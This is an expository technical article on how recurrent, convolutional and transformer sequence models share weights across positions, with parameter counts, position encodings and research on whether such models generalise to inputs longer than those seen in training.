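# Fixed parameter counts in recurrent and convolutional sequence models, and generalisation to longer inputs

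## How sequence models reuse the same weights at every step

A sequence model is a neural network whose input is an ordered series of items, such as the words of a sentence, the frames of a sound recording or the digits of a binary string. Recurrent and convolutional networks, two long-established kinds, apply the same parameters, or weights, at every position in the series. Training adjusts the weights, and afterwards they stay fixed. This reuse is called weight sharing over time, and it lets one network read ten items or ten thousand with the same number of weights. According to textbooks, it should also let such networks handle lengths they never met in training and learn from fewer examples. Transformers have taken over much of the work that recurrent networks used to do, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Recurrent Neural Networks*, though recurrent networks remain a staple of the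 field.

Weight sharing addresses two problems with ordinary feedforward networks, which have one input slot for each position and separate weights for each slot. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, objected that the input layer must be wide enough for the longest pattern the network will ever receive, which puts a rigid limit on duration. Elman thought the second problem was more serious. The strings 011100000 and 000111000 contain the same pattern two places apart, but they are quite dissimilar as vectors, and what the network learns about one does not carry over to the other.

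### The recurrent step, unrolled

A recurrent network reads one item at a time and carries a summary of what it has read from each step to the next. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Learning*, a widely used textbook, develop most of their account from this simple form:

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$$

The vector $x_t$ is the input at position $t$, and $h_t$ is the hidden state, or summary, which has the same size at every step. The matrix $W$ multiplies the previous hidden state, the matrix $U$ multiplies the current input, $b$ is a constant offset, and tanh maps each entry into the range from −1 to 1. The right-hand side is the step function, the learned rule that turns the previous hidden state and the current input into the next hidden state.

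Writing out the first three steps, from a starting state $h_0$ that is often all zeros, gives

$$h_1 = \tanh(W h_0 + U x_1 + b)$$
$$h_2 = \tanh(W h_1 + U x_2 + b)$$
$$h_3 = \tanh(W h_2 + U x_3 + b)$$

This is unrolling. Substituting each line into the next turns the loop into an ordinary feedforward network three layers deep:

$$h_3 = \tanh(W \tanh(W \tanh(W h_0 + U x_1 + b) + U x_2 + b) + U x_3 + b)$$

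$W$, $U$ and $b$ each appear three times, with the same values each time. A fourth item would add a fourth layer with the same $W$, $U$ and $b$, so the number of parameters would not change.

To produce an output at each position, the network usually passes the hidden state through an output layer, $o_t = V h_t + c$. This per-step layer (some software calls it "time-distributed") processes each position separately, using the same $V$ and $c$ every time.

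A one-dimensional convolution shares weights in a different way. It has no state to carry forward. Each output depends on a short window of neighbouring inputs, and the window slides along the sequence with its weights unchanged. For a window of three,

$$y_t = f(K_0 x_t + K_1 x_{t-1} + K_2 x_{t-2} + b)$$

where $f$ is some fixed nonlinear function and the matrices $K_0$, $K_1$ and $K_2$, together called the kernel, are the same for every $t$. Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues (1989), in *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks*, give a concrete case. Their network received speech as a series of 10-millisecond frames, each holding 16 numbers for the energy in 16 frequency bands. A unit in the first layer looked at three successive frames, so it had 16 × 3 = 48 weights. A clip of 15 frames has 13 places where a three-frame window fits, and the unit used the same 48 weights at all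 13.

### One update for all positions

Training has to keep every copy of $W$ in the unrolled network identical. If each copy could change independently, the copies would differ after the first update and the network would no longer be recurrent.

The standard training method, backpropagation, works backwards from the error in the output and computes the gradient, which records how much a small change in each weight would change the error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations*, gave the recipe for shared weights: work out the change that each copy of a weight calls for, add these changes up, and apply the sum to the weight. For the recurrent network above and a sequence of $n$ items with total error $L$, this comes to

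$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{diag}(1 - h_t^2)\,(\nabla_{h_t} L)\,h_{t-1}^\top$$

Each term in the sum is the gradient that step $t$ would contribute if it had its own copy of $W$. The factor $\nabla_{h_t} L$ measures how the error changes with the hidden state at step $t$, including that state's influence through all later steps. The factor $1 - h_t^2$ is the slope of tanh, and $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state, which $W$ multiplies at step $t$.

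Waibel and colleagues averaged the weight changes over the copies instead of summing them. With a fixed number of copies, the two results differ only by a constant factor, which can be offset by adjusting the size of the training step.

For recurrent networks, the procedure is called backpropagation through time. Werbos (1990), in *Backpropagation Through Time*, dates the first practical application of backpropagation to 1974, in a model for predicting nationalism and social communications, so the mathematics was never specific to neural networks.

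Summing the gradient over steps explains much of the appeal of sharing weights. A sequence of 100 items contributes 100 terms to the gradient of the same few matrices, and whatever the network learns at position 3 applies immediately at position 90. However, if no training sequence is longer than 100 items, the sum never includes a term for step 101.

### Training length and the parity task

The training length $T$ is the length of the longest sequence in a model's training data. Length generalisation means staying accurate on sequences longer than $T$. This is stricter than the usual requirement in machine learning, which is to do well on new examples of the same kind as the training examples. A model that does very well on unseen sequences of length $T$ can still do badly at $2T$.

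Parity makes a convenient test. The input is a string of 0s and 1s, and the question at each position is whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Anyone can answer it for a string of any length by remembering a single bit, which starts at 0, and following two lines of instructions:

- on reading a 0, leave the bit alone;
- on reading a 1, flip it.

For the string 1, 0, 1, 1 the answers are 1, 1, 0, 1. The task requires one bit of memory, whether the string has four digits or four million. The rule has only four cases (the stored bit is 0 or 1, and the input is 0 or 1), and strings of length two cover all of them. A learner that knew it was looking for a one-bit rule would learn nothing more from longer strings.

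Without that knowledge, parity is hard. Changing any one digit reverses the answer, so the strings that look most alike need opposite outputs, which is why Rumelhart and colleagues called it a very difficult problem. They trained layered feedforward networks on strings of two to eight digits and reported that this design needs at least $N$ hidden units (the units between input and output) for strings of length $N$. The trained networks solved the problem by counting. The first hidden unit came on if at least one input was on, the second if at least two were, and so on, and the output unit alternately added and subtracted these signals. One four-digit network learned this solution after 2,825 presentations of each of the sixteen possible strings. It had no fifth input line, so it could not be tested on five digits. A recurrent network can be tested on longer strings, which makes parity useful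 where its performance on them is in dispute.

### Where the idea came from

Sharing parameters over time predates its use in neural networks. An earlier draft of *Sequence Modeling*, the tenth chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning*, gives hidden Markov models as its first example, citing a 1986 paper by Rabiner and Juang. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as the observed output of a system that moves randomly among a finite set of states. It uses the same table of transition probabilities at every time step, so it can model sequences of varying length.

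Rumelhart and colleagues applied the idea to networks trained by backpropagation. They started from Minsky and Papert's observation that every recurrent network has a feedforward equivalent that behaves identically over a finite period. To build the equivalent, one copies the units for each time step and keeps each weight the same in every copy.

They used the same constraint on images, to distinguish a T from a C in any position and any of four orientations. Each hidden unit received input from its own 3 × 3 patch of the image, and all the units had identical weights. Learning in one part of the image therefore carried over to the rest, and they noted that the method extended readily to arbitrarily large images. Since position no longer mattered, they needed to present only eight patterns, one for each letter in each orientation. They had already made both of the later textbook claims, but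 about space instead of time.

A footnote in the same chapter gives an early warning that a network can reuse the same weights at every step, be correct at the step checked in training, and still have learned a different rule from the intended one. The networks had to shift a pattern of bits on three or five units two places to the left in two time steps. The obvious solution is to shift one place per step, and the networks always found it when the experimenters forced the offsets to be negative. Without that constraint, some networks found other solutions, such as passing through the complement of the shifted pattern (every bit flipped). Those networks matched a true shift register after even numbers of steps but not after odd ones.

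Convolution over time came from speech recognition. Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues described the time-delay neural network in a technical report in October 1987 and a journal version in 1989. Their network distinguished the sounds "B", "D" and "G" with 98.5% accuracy on 1,946 test items from three speakers, compared with 93.7% for the best of their hidden Markov models. They wanted a detector that would respond to a sound regardless of exactly when it occurred. They also wanted few weights relative to the training data, so that the network would have to extract regularities.

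Lang, Waibel and Hinton (1990), in *A Time-Delay Neural Network Architecture for Isolated Word Recognition*, came closer to testing length. Their task was to distinguish the spoken letters B, D, E and V in noisy recordings of 100 speakers, with 372 recordings for training. The small training set limited how many connections they could train properly, which they addressed partly by tying weights together across time. They trained the final network on 216-millisecond sections, including "counter-example" sections from elsewhere in each recording, for which the target was zero on every output. Then they slid the network across whole recordings of 0.3 to 6.4 seconds and took the strongest output anywhere as the answer. It classified 90.9% of the test recordings correctly, compared with 80% for IBM's standard hidden Markov model and 94% for human listeners.

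The network succeeds on inputs much longer than the training sections partly because the cue that separates "bee" from "dee" is brief. The network only has to find that short moment, and doesn't need to combine evidence from distant parts of the recording. Parity, by contrast, depends on every digit in the input.

Elman gave the recurrent network its standard form, in which "context units" hold a copy of the previous hidden state. In one of the first experiments, Elman built a stream of 3,000 bits in which every third bit was the parity of the two before it, meaning their exclusive-or (1 if they differ, 0 if they match). Although the stream was long, each of these bits depended on only the previous two. A network with two hidden units had to predict the next bit at each step. After 600 passes through the stream, its error dropped at every third bit, the only places where prediction was possible.

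Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained Elman's design on strings from a finite-state grammar, a set of rules for generating strings by moving among a finite number of states. They found that the network could become "a perfect finite-state recognizer" for that grammar. Parity is a problem of this kind, with two states. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, then asked how a "fixed-resource system" could accommodate the apparently open-ended nature of language.

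### The two textbook claims

By 2016 the idea was standard teaching. In *Sequence Modeling*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville compare two ways of computing a hidden state from everything the network has read. The network could learn a separate function for each length, with $t$ inputs at time $t$, or learn a single step function and apply it repeatedly. The step function takes one state and one item however long the history is, so its input size is fixed and it can use the same parameters at every step. They conclude that a model built this way can generalise to "sequence lengths that did not appear in the training set" and needs "far fewer training examples than would be required without parameter sharing".

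Their example is a pair of sentences, "I went to Nepal in 2009" and "In 2009, I went to Nepal." A model that has to extract the year should recognise 2009 whether it is the sixth word or the second. A fully connected feedforward network has separate weights for each position, so it would have to learn the rules of the language separately at each one, while a recurrent network shares its weights across positions and learns the rules once. In *Lecture 12* of a university machine learning course, Shiu (2021) makes the same point with a sentence about starting a PhD in Madison.

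Both Nepal sentences are six words long, so the example mostly supports the second claim, by showing why sharing helps when the same information appears in different positions. The first claim rests on the contrast with a model that has separate parameters for every time step, which would have none to apply at a step it had never trained on. Some form of sharing is therefore necessary for longer inputs, though it may not be enough.

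The textbook adds that sharing weights assumes the relationship between one time step and the next does not depend on $t$, a property called stationarity. The network could take $t$ as an extra input and learn any dependence on time, but it would then have to extrapolate to values of $t$ it had never seen. Parity meets the condition exactly, since its two-line rule is the same at every digit.

In its strongest form, the first claim is that a recurrent network trained on parity for strings of up to 20 digits will also be correct on strings of 200 and 2,000 digits. The second claim is that it will learn parity from far fewer of the 1,048,576 strings of length 20 than a network with separate weights for every position would need.

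## What is fixed and what still grows with length

Both textbook claims start from the fact that a recurrent or convolutional network has the same number of parameters however long its input is. Running any trained network leaves its parameter count unchanged, so the precise claim is about how many parameters a design needs for different input lengths. Suppose the size of each input item, the size of the hidden state, the number of layers and every other setting that does not depend on length are fixed. Let $P(T)$ be the number of parameters a network of this design needs to accept sequences of up to $T$ items. The parameter count is independent of length if $P(T)$ is the same for every $T$.

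Recurrent and convolutional layers also meet a stronger condition, that one set of trained parameters produces an output for inputs of any length. The network can therefore run on a longer input without new or retrained weights, though its output may be wrong.

### Counting one layer

Suppose that each input item is a vector of $d = 64$ numbers and that the layer produces vectors of $m = 128$ numbers. Five common layers then have these counts:

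| Layer | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step layer | $md + m$ | 8,320 |
| Simple recurrent layer | $m^2 + md + m$ | 24,704 |
| Convolution of width $k = 5$ | $kmd + m$ | 41,088 |
| LSTM | $4(m^2 + md + m)$ | 98,816 |
| Dense layer on the flattened sequence | $mdT + m$ | 819,328 at $T = 100$; 81,920,128 at $T = 10{,}000$ |

In the simple recurrent layer, $W$ has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries, $U$ has 128 × 64 = 8,192 and $b$ has 128. The LSTM (long short-term memory), also a recurrent layer, has four such sets of weights. Three compute gates, which are multipliers between 0 and 1 that set how much of its memory the layer erases, writes and passes on. The fourth computes the new content. The count in the table assumes one bias vector per set. Some software keeps two, which gives 99,328 parameters for a mathematically equivalent layer. The convolution has five 128 × 64 matrices, one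 for each place in its window. A per-step layer is a convolution of width one.

The dense layer joins the $T$ input vectors end to end into one vector of $64T$ numbers, so each of its 128 outputs needs $64T$ weights. Including biases, the layer has $8{,}192T + 128$ parameters, 33 times as many as the simple recurrent layer at $T = 100$ and about 3,300 times as many at $T = 10{,}000$. It produces only one output vector for the whole sequence, while the other four layers produce one at every position. A dense layer that produced one at every position would need $8{,}192T^2 + 128T$ parameters, or 81,932,800 at $T = 100$.

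A single length-dependent layer makes the parameter count of the whole network depend on input length. If a classifier with ten classes flattens the outputs of the convolution and feeds them to a dense layer, that layer has $1{,}280T + 10$ parameters. At $T = 100$ this is 128,010, three times as many as the convolution below it, and a layer built for that length accepts no other. If the network instead takes the average or the maximum over positions, the last layer always receives 128 numbers and needs 1,290 parameters. The letter recogniser of Lang and colleagues used the maximum.

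### Costs that still grow

The amount of computation grows with the length of the input, even though the number of parameters is fixed. The simple recurrent layer performs 24,576 multiplications at every step, so it needs about 2.5 million for 100 items and 246 million for 10,000. *Sequence Modeling* points out that extra processors cannot shorten the run, because each step needs the hidden state from the previous one.

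Training also takes memory in proportion to length. Backpropagation through time works backwards through the hidden states, so the computer has to store all of them, and each is 128 numbers. After 193 steps the stored states contain as many numbers as the layer has parameters, and after 10,000 steps they contain 52 times as many. After training, the network can discard each state as soon as it has computed the next.

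Transformers cannot discard earlier items so easily. Their central component, the attention layer, turns each item into a query, a key and a value, all of which are vectors. At each position, the layer compares the query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. With the sizes used above, the three matrices that produce queries, keys and values have 3 × 8,192 = 24,576 entries at any length. But the number of comparisons is $T(T+1)/2$, which is 5,050 for 100 items and about 50 million for 10,000. A transformer that generates text also stores every earlier key and value to avoid recomputing them. In each attention layer, this attention cache grows by 256 numbers per position and reaches 2.56 million at position 10,000.

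A recurrent layer has no such cache, because its hidden state is fixed in size too. The simple recurrent layer carries 128 numbers forward, and the LSTM carries two vectors of 128. A fixed state size doesn't depend on a fixed parameter count, though people often confuse the two. An attention layer has a fixed number of parameters, but its memory grows with the length of the input. A recurrent layer with its own $W$, $U$ and $b$ at every step would have a fixed hidden state and $24{,}704T$ parameters, or about 2.5 million at $T = 100$. *Sequence Modeling* describes the hidden state as a necessarily lossy summary, since it maps a sequence of any length to a vector of fixed size. The parameter count does not measure this limit on recurrent networks.

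### Designs whose parameters grow

Some designs share weights heavily but still have a parameter count that grows with input length. *MLP-Mixer* (2021) introduced an image network without attention or convolution. The network cuts an image into $S$ patches and represents each patch by $C$ numbers, or channels. A small feedforward network processes each patch separately with the same weights, like a per-step layer. A second feedforward network, the token-mixing network, takes one channel at a time and combines its values across all $S$ patches, using the same weights for every channel.

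For $S$ patches and a hidden layer of width $D_S$, the token-mixing network needs about $2SD_S$ weights, leaving out biases. The designer picks $D_S$ independently of $S$, so the number of weights grows linearly with $S$. A square image 224 pixels wide, split into patches 16 pixels wide, has 196 patches, and a hidden width of 256 gives 100,352 weights. Doubling the image's width and height gives 784 patches and 401,408 weights. All channels share these weights, but each weight is tied to one position in the sequence, so a network built for 196 patches has no weights for a 197th. Because the weights are tied to positions, the network's output can depend on patch order without any extra position information.

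This is awkward for text. *HyperMixer* (2022) describes the simple workaround of assuming a maximum length, padding every text to that length and masking out the padding. *A Unified View of Long-Sequence Models towards Modeling Million-Scale Dependencies* (2023) writes token mixing in a simplified form as one learned $L \times L$ matrix, where $L$ is the sequence length. A full matrix like this would have 10,000 entries for a sequence of 100 items and 100 million for one of 10,000.

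A convolution's parameter count also grows with input length if its kernel has to be as long as the input. Setting $k = T$ in the formula for the convolution gives $8{,}192T + 128$ parameters, the same as for the dense layer on the flattened sequence. *CKConv* (Romero, Kuzina and colleagues, 2021) compares its own model, which has about 100,000 parameters, with an equivalent conventional convolutional network that uses full-length kernels. The conventional network would need 2.14 million parameters for images read as sequences of 784 pixels, and 46.68 million for speech recordings of 16,000 samples. A short kernel avoids this growth, but the network then needs many layers to cover a long input.

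In some models the parameter count grows with length, but slowly. *What Makes Convolutional Models Great on Long Sequence Modeling?* (2022) builds a full-length kernel out of sub-kernels with the same number of parameters each. Linear interpolation stretches the later sub-kernels over longer spans, and a decay factor shrinks their weights. Because the spans double, the number of sub-kernels grows only with the logarithm of the length. With 32 parameters per sub-kernel, a kernel of length 1,024 takes 192 parameters per channel and one of length 16,384 takes 320. A model trained at length 1,024 would have no trained values for the four extra sub-kernels needed at 16,384.

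### Long kernels from a fixed set of parameters

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) calls a kernel explicit if training adjusts each of its values directly, and implicit if a parameterised function computes them, $h_t = \gamma_\theta(t)$. An implicit kernel can be as long as the input without adding parameters to $\theta$.

A linear recurrence is one way to get such a function. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, built their model S4 on a recurrent step with no nonlinearity:

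$$x_k = A x_{k-1} + B u_k, \qquad y_k = C x_k$$

The input $u_k$ and the output $y_k$ are single numbers, and the state $x_k$ has $N$ numbers. Starting from a state of zeros and unrolling gives

$$y_0 = CB\,u_0$$
$$y_1 = CAB\,u_0 + CB\,u_1$$
$$y_2 = CA^2B\,u_0 + CAB\,u_1 + CB\,u_2$$

The weight on each input depends only on how many steps ago it arrived. The recurrence is therefore also a convolution, and its kernel is

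$$(CB,\; CAB,\; CA^2B,\; \dots,\; CA^{L-1}B)$$

If the state is a single number, with $A = 0.5$ and $B = C = 1$, the kernel is 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, continuing for as many terms as the input requires. S4 specifies the full kernel with five vectors of length $N$ and a step size, whatever the input length $L$. Computing the kernel still takes longer for longer inputs. Multiplying by $A$ repeatedly would take on the order of $N^2L$ operations, and the paper's main technical contribution is a method that needs roughly $N + L$, up to logarithmic factors. Computing the kernel lets S4 train on all positions in parallel, as a convolution. It can then generate one step at a time, as a recurrence.

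In a model like this, how far back the kernel reaches depends on the learned value of $A$, not on the number of parameters. With $A = 0.5$, the weight on an input falls below one millionth after 20 steps, while with $A = 0.99$ it is still 0.82. Poli and colleagues make the same point for state space models in general. An explicit kernel, by contrast, needs more parameters to reach further back.

Romero and colleagues use a small neural network to generate the convolution kernel. The network receives a distance, such as "12 steps ago", and outputs the kernel's value at that distance, so a kernel of 16,000 values requires running the same network 16,000 times. On a task that requires copying symbols across a long gap, a model with about 16,000 parameters succeeded at every length they tried from 100 to 6,000, with no change to its structure. A conventional convolutional network of the same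 size, whose window depends on its depth and kernel width, succeeded at length 1,000 but not 3,000. These results show which lengths each design can learn, but the comparison did not involve training on short sequences and testing on long ones. The memory needed for activations still grows in proportion to length, which Romero and colleagues list as a limitation.

Hyena also generates its kernels with a small feedforward network, multiplies them by a decaying window, and alternates these long convolutions with elementwise multiplication by other projections of the input. For an input of length $L$, its computation grows as $L \log L$, compared with $L^2$ for attention.

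All of these models can produce a kernel value for a distance not seen in training. The small network in CKConv will return a value for a distance of 20,000 even if no training sequence was longer than 16,000, but that value was never tested during training.

### Position tables

Transformers can also have a part whose parameter count depends on the maximum input length. A weighted average doesn't depend on the order of its items, so designers usually give the model explicit information about position, called a position encoding. The most direct kind is a table with one trained vector per position, which the model adds to the vector for the item at that position. The smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has a table of 1,024 rows and 768 columns, or 786,432 parameters. A table of the same width for 10,000 positions would need 7,680,000.

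A learned position table's lack of vectors for positions past its maximum length matters more than its growing parameter count. GPT-2 has no vector for position 1,025, so it can't process an input that long without a change to the model. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, note the same restriction in GPT-3 and Meta's OPT. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) gives both problems as reasons why learned tables are hard to fit into a theory of generalisation to longer inputs.

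Making the table larger in advance does not solve the problem. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) explain that if no training sequence goes beyond position 16, row 17 never enters the computation, so its gradient is exactly zero at every update. The row keeps its random starting value or, if training includes a penalty that shrinks weights, decays towards zero. They tested this with a single attention layer that had to copy the token just before the last one, training it on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens and testing it on sequences of up to 48. With a learned table, accuracy was perfect within the training range and about 0.07 beyond it, where guessing gives 0.05. Accuracy beyond the training range was still at chance when they stretched the trained rows over the longer range, reused the last trained row or rescaled the position numbers.

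Other encodings have no table to outgrow. The original transformer used fixed sine and cosine waves. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance. The T5 encoding learns one bias for each of a limited number of distance ranges, and everything beyond a threshold falls into the last range. Rotary encoding, which is common in current language models, splits queries and keys into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to its position. For one pair that turns by $\theta$ per position, with the query at position $n$ and the key at position $t$,

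$$(R_{n\theta}\, q)^\top (R_{t\theta}\, k) = q^\top R_{(t-n)\theta}\, k$$

where $R_\alpha$ is rotation by the angle $\alpha$. The two rotations partly cancel, and the score depends only on the distance $t - n$. Rotary encoding has no trained parameters at all.

In the copying experiment, the layer with rotary encoding put its peak of attention on the right token at every length. Its accuracy still fell, from 1.00 at length 12 to 0.83 at length 48. Singh and colleagues trace the decline to the weighted average. If $\bar r$ is the average weight of the other tokens relative to the right one, the right token's share of attention in a sequence of $L$ tokens is

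$$a(L) = \frac{1}{1 + (L-1)\,\bar r}$$

Each extra token takes a little of the total. The fitted curve, which has a slightly more flexible form, gives a share of about 0.87 at length 16 and 0.54 at length 48. The layer has learned the right rule and has all the parameters it needs, but the longer sum alone reduces its accuracy.

### Transformers share their weights too

Like a recurrent network, a transformer without a learned table of position embeddings has a parameter count that doesn't depend on sequence length. It uses the same query, key and value matrices and the same feedforward layers at every position. Poli and colleagues list this independence from length among the properties of attention that they wanted Hyena to keep. If a fixed parameter count were enough for accuracy on longer inputs, transformers should be accurate on them too.

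In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on inputs of sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, using three model sizes and nine ways of handling position. None of the nine adds parameters as the input grows. Five of them (no encoding, sine waves, rotary, a rescaled rotary variant and ALiBi) have no trained parameters, so models of the same size that use any of these five have identical parameter counts. They counted a task as solved if one trained model stayed above 90% accuracy, adjusted for guessing, at every tested size.

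The results depended strongly on the encoding, and no encoding worked for every task:

- Sine waves worked for reporting the symbol at a given address among the first 20 positions.
- Encodings based on distance worked for finding the last earlier occurrence of the current symbol and reporting what followed it. Five of the 27 combinations of size and encoding solved this task.
- For nested brackets of unlimited depth, only a transformer with no position encoding succeeded, in one of five training runs for one of the 27 combinations.
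- Nothing worked for parity. In a separate experiment on strings of just eight digits, with 65,536 training examples, the trained models were right on between 49.7% and 59.1% of the training examples themselves, so the difficulty began well before any question of longer inputs.

These were small networks that had to answer in a single pass. GPT-5, a large language model from 2025, solved most of the tasks Altabaa and colleagues gave it at sizes up to 128 when they let it reason step by step.

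In 2023, Kazemnejad and colleagues trained transformers of about 107 million weights on ten tasks, mostly training on lengths up to 20 and testing on lengths up to 40. Transformers with no position encoding did best overall on the longer inputs, the T5 encoding came close, and rotary and sine-wave encodings did poorly. In the 2026 results, sine-wave encoding does well on some tasks and having no encoding is not always best, which suggests that the 2023 ranking partly reflected the choice of tasks.

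The most direct evidence comes from changing the positional encoding of a single model. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) trained a language model of half a billion parameters with rotary encoding on 14 billion tokens, then removed the encoding and trained for another 2 billion tokens at the original length. The parameter count did not change, because rotary encoding has no trained parameters. They then tested the model on three tasks that involve finding planted facts in texts twice as long as any in training. A model that kept rotary encoding throughout scored 0% on all three. The model whose encoding was removed partway scored 28.0%, 41.6% and 23.3%, and one trained without any encoding from the start scored 9.2%, 36.2% and 21.4%.

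One explanation for poor performance on longer texts is that they produce rotations that did not occur in training. In a typical setup with 32 pairs of numbers per query, the slowest pair turns through only about 4.3 radians over 32,000 positions, less than a full circle. Over 64,000 positions it turns through 8.5 radians, so the trained matrices receive new angles at the longer distances.

The three models in this comparison have the same number of parameters and apply them in the same way at every position, but they differ widely on longer inputs, so the parameter count cannot explain which models generalise. A model that uses the same weights at every position may not even reuse what it learns at one length when it handles another. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) found that, on state-tracking tasks such as parity, transformers learn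 largely separate solutions for different lengths, while recurrent networks share what they learn across lengths.

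## Being defined at every length and being right at every length

A recurrent network is defined at every length: it produces an output however long the input is. To conclude that the output is also right, the textbook inference needs five premises:

1. The task follows one rule, repeated at every step.
2. Some setting of the model's weights carries out that rule.
3. Training finds such a setting, and not one that gives the same answers up to the training length $T$ and different answers afterwards.
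4. The model correctly handles the hidden states it reaches on longer inputs.
5. The hidden state has enough room and numerical precision for everything the task requires the model to remember.

Weight sharing does not guarantee that a model is right at every length. Even a model that has learned nearly the right rule can go wrong on longer inputs, because training usually produces an approximation that works on the hidden states seen in training but may not work on others.

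The assumption that one rule applies at every step can fail on sequences longer than those in training. For example, a network might be trained to forecast an office building's daily electricity use from sequences that all start on a Monday and last at most five days. The rule "about the same as yesterday" fits all of the training data but fails on day six, a Saturday. A network could represent the whole week with one repeated rule by counting the days, but it can't learn what happens on day six from training sequences that never include a Saturday.

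Parity and the simpler task of returning the current input both follow one repeated rule. A network can still fail on such tasks because it learned the wrong rule in training.

### A model that is right up to length four

Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and colleagues (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation*, construct a recurrent model that fits its training data perfectly and fails on longer sequences. The task is to return the current input and ignore everything before it. The model is linear:

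$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

Suppose the state has four cells. At each step, $A$ moves the content of every cell along by one place, and the content of cell 4 returns to cell 1. $B$ adds the new input to cell 1, and $C$ reads cell 1 as the output. Starting from empty cells, the state develops like this:

| Step | Cell 1 (output) | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
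| 1 | $x_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | $x_2$ | $x_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | $x_3$ | $x_2$ | $x_1$ | 0 |
| 4 | $x_4$ | $x_3$ | $x_2$ | $x_1$ |
| 5 | $x_5 + x_1$ | $x_4$ | $x_3$ | $x_2$ |
| 6 | $x_6 + x_2$ | $x_5 + x_1$ | $x_4$ | $x_3$ |

For the first four steps the output equals the current input, whatever the numbers are. At step 5 the first input has circled back to cell 1, so the model returns $x_5 + x_1$. At step 9 it returns $x_9 + x_5 + x_1$.

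A model with the same $B$ and $C$ but with $A = 0$ is right at every length. The two models have the same number of parameters and share them over time in the same way. Neither makes errors on sequences of up to four items, so no amount of extra training data of those lengths could distinguish them.

### What training to length T leaves open

The same problem can arise in any linear recurrent model. Like S4, such a model is also a convolution:

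$$y_t = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} C A^k B\, x_{t-k}$$

The kernel $CB, CAB, CA^2B, \dots$ is the model's impulse response, meaning its outputs when the input is a single 1 followed by zeros. The response is $1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, \dots$ for the model with $A = 0$ and $1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, \dots$ for the cyclic shift.

An input of length $T$ involves only the first $T$ terms, up to $CA^{T-1}B$. Suppose the inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct output is $w^*$ times the current input. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues show that half the expected squared error at step $T$ is then

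$$\tfrac{1}{2}(CB - w^*)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{T-1} (CA^kB)^2$$

Training can drive this to zero without any constraint on $CA^TB$ or the terms after it.

The first $T$ terms determine the rest if the state is small enough. When $A$ has $d$ rows, $A^d$ is a weighted sum of the lower powers of $A$ by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem. Each term of the impulse response is therefore a fixed weighted sum of the $d$ terms before it, so once $d$ terms in a row are zero, all later terms are zero. On this task, a linear model that fits sequences longer than its number of state cells must be right at every length. Training at length 5 would have revealed the cyclic shift's error. With 128 cells, as in the layers counted above, the guarantee requires training sequences of length at least 129.

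Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, consider linear recurrent networks that predict the next item in a series, where each item consists of $m$ numbers and the state has at least $mT$ cells. They prove that, with enough varied training data, all the networks that minimise the training error have the same first $T$ terms in their impulse responses. With a state this large, the weights in the Cayley–Hamilton sum, which gives the later terms, can take any values without increasing the training error. Some of the resulting impulse responses fade and others grow exponentially.

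### What gradient descent selects

When many weight settings fit the training data equally well, the training method determines which one the network learns. Gradient descent tends to reach some of these solutions and not others, which researchers call its implicit bias.

Cohen-Karlik and colleagues study the task of returning a positive multiple of the current input. They prove that if gradient descent reaches zero error, the model is right at every length. They assume unlimited training data of length three or more and a special starting point, in which $A$ is a symmetric matrix and $C$ is the transpose of $B$.

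The proof is short. Gradient descent preserves the symmetry at every update, which already excludes the cyclic shift, since its matrix is not symmetric. A symmetric matrix stretches or shrinks vectors along perpendicular directions. If $\lambda_i$ is the factor for direction $i$ and $u_i$ is the component of $B$ in that direction, then

$$C A^k B = \sum_i u_i^2 \lambda_i^k$$

Zero error at length three requires $CA^2B = \sum_i u_i^2\lambda_i^2 = 0$. This sum of squares is zero only if every $u_i\lambda_i$ is zero, and then $CA^kB$ is also zero for every later $k$.

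The guarantee holds only if the error is exactly zero. Suppose one direction has $\lambda = 2$ and $u^2 = 0.001$, and every other $\lambda$ is zero. The impulse response after the first term is 0.002, 0.004, 0.008 and so on. $CB$ is only 0.001 too large, and the training loss at length three is about 0.00001, which would pass for a perfect fit in most experiments. But the weight on an input from 20 steps ago is above 1,000.

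Cohen-Karlik and colleagues dropped the special starting point in their experiments. They trained a linear network, an LSTM and a GRU (gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM), each with 30 state cells, on sequences of length 5 and tested them up to length 15. All three stayed accurate, both on this task and when a linear system with three cells of memory generated the correct output. To check that bad solutions were possible, they also trained the same networks with deliberately wrong targets for the later steps. Those networks fitted length 5 and failed beyond it. Ordinary training therefore avoided bad solutions that existed, at least on these small tasks.

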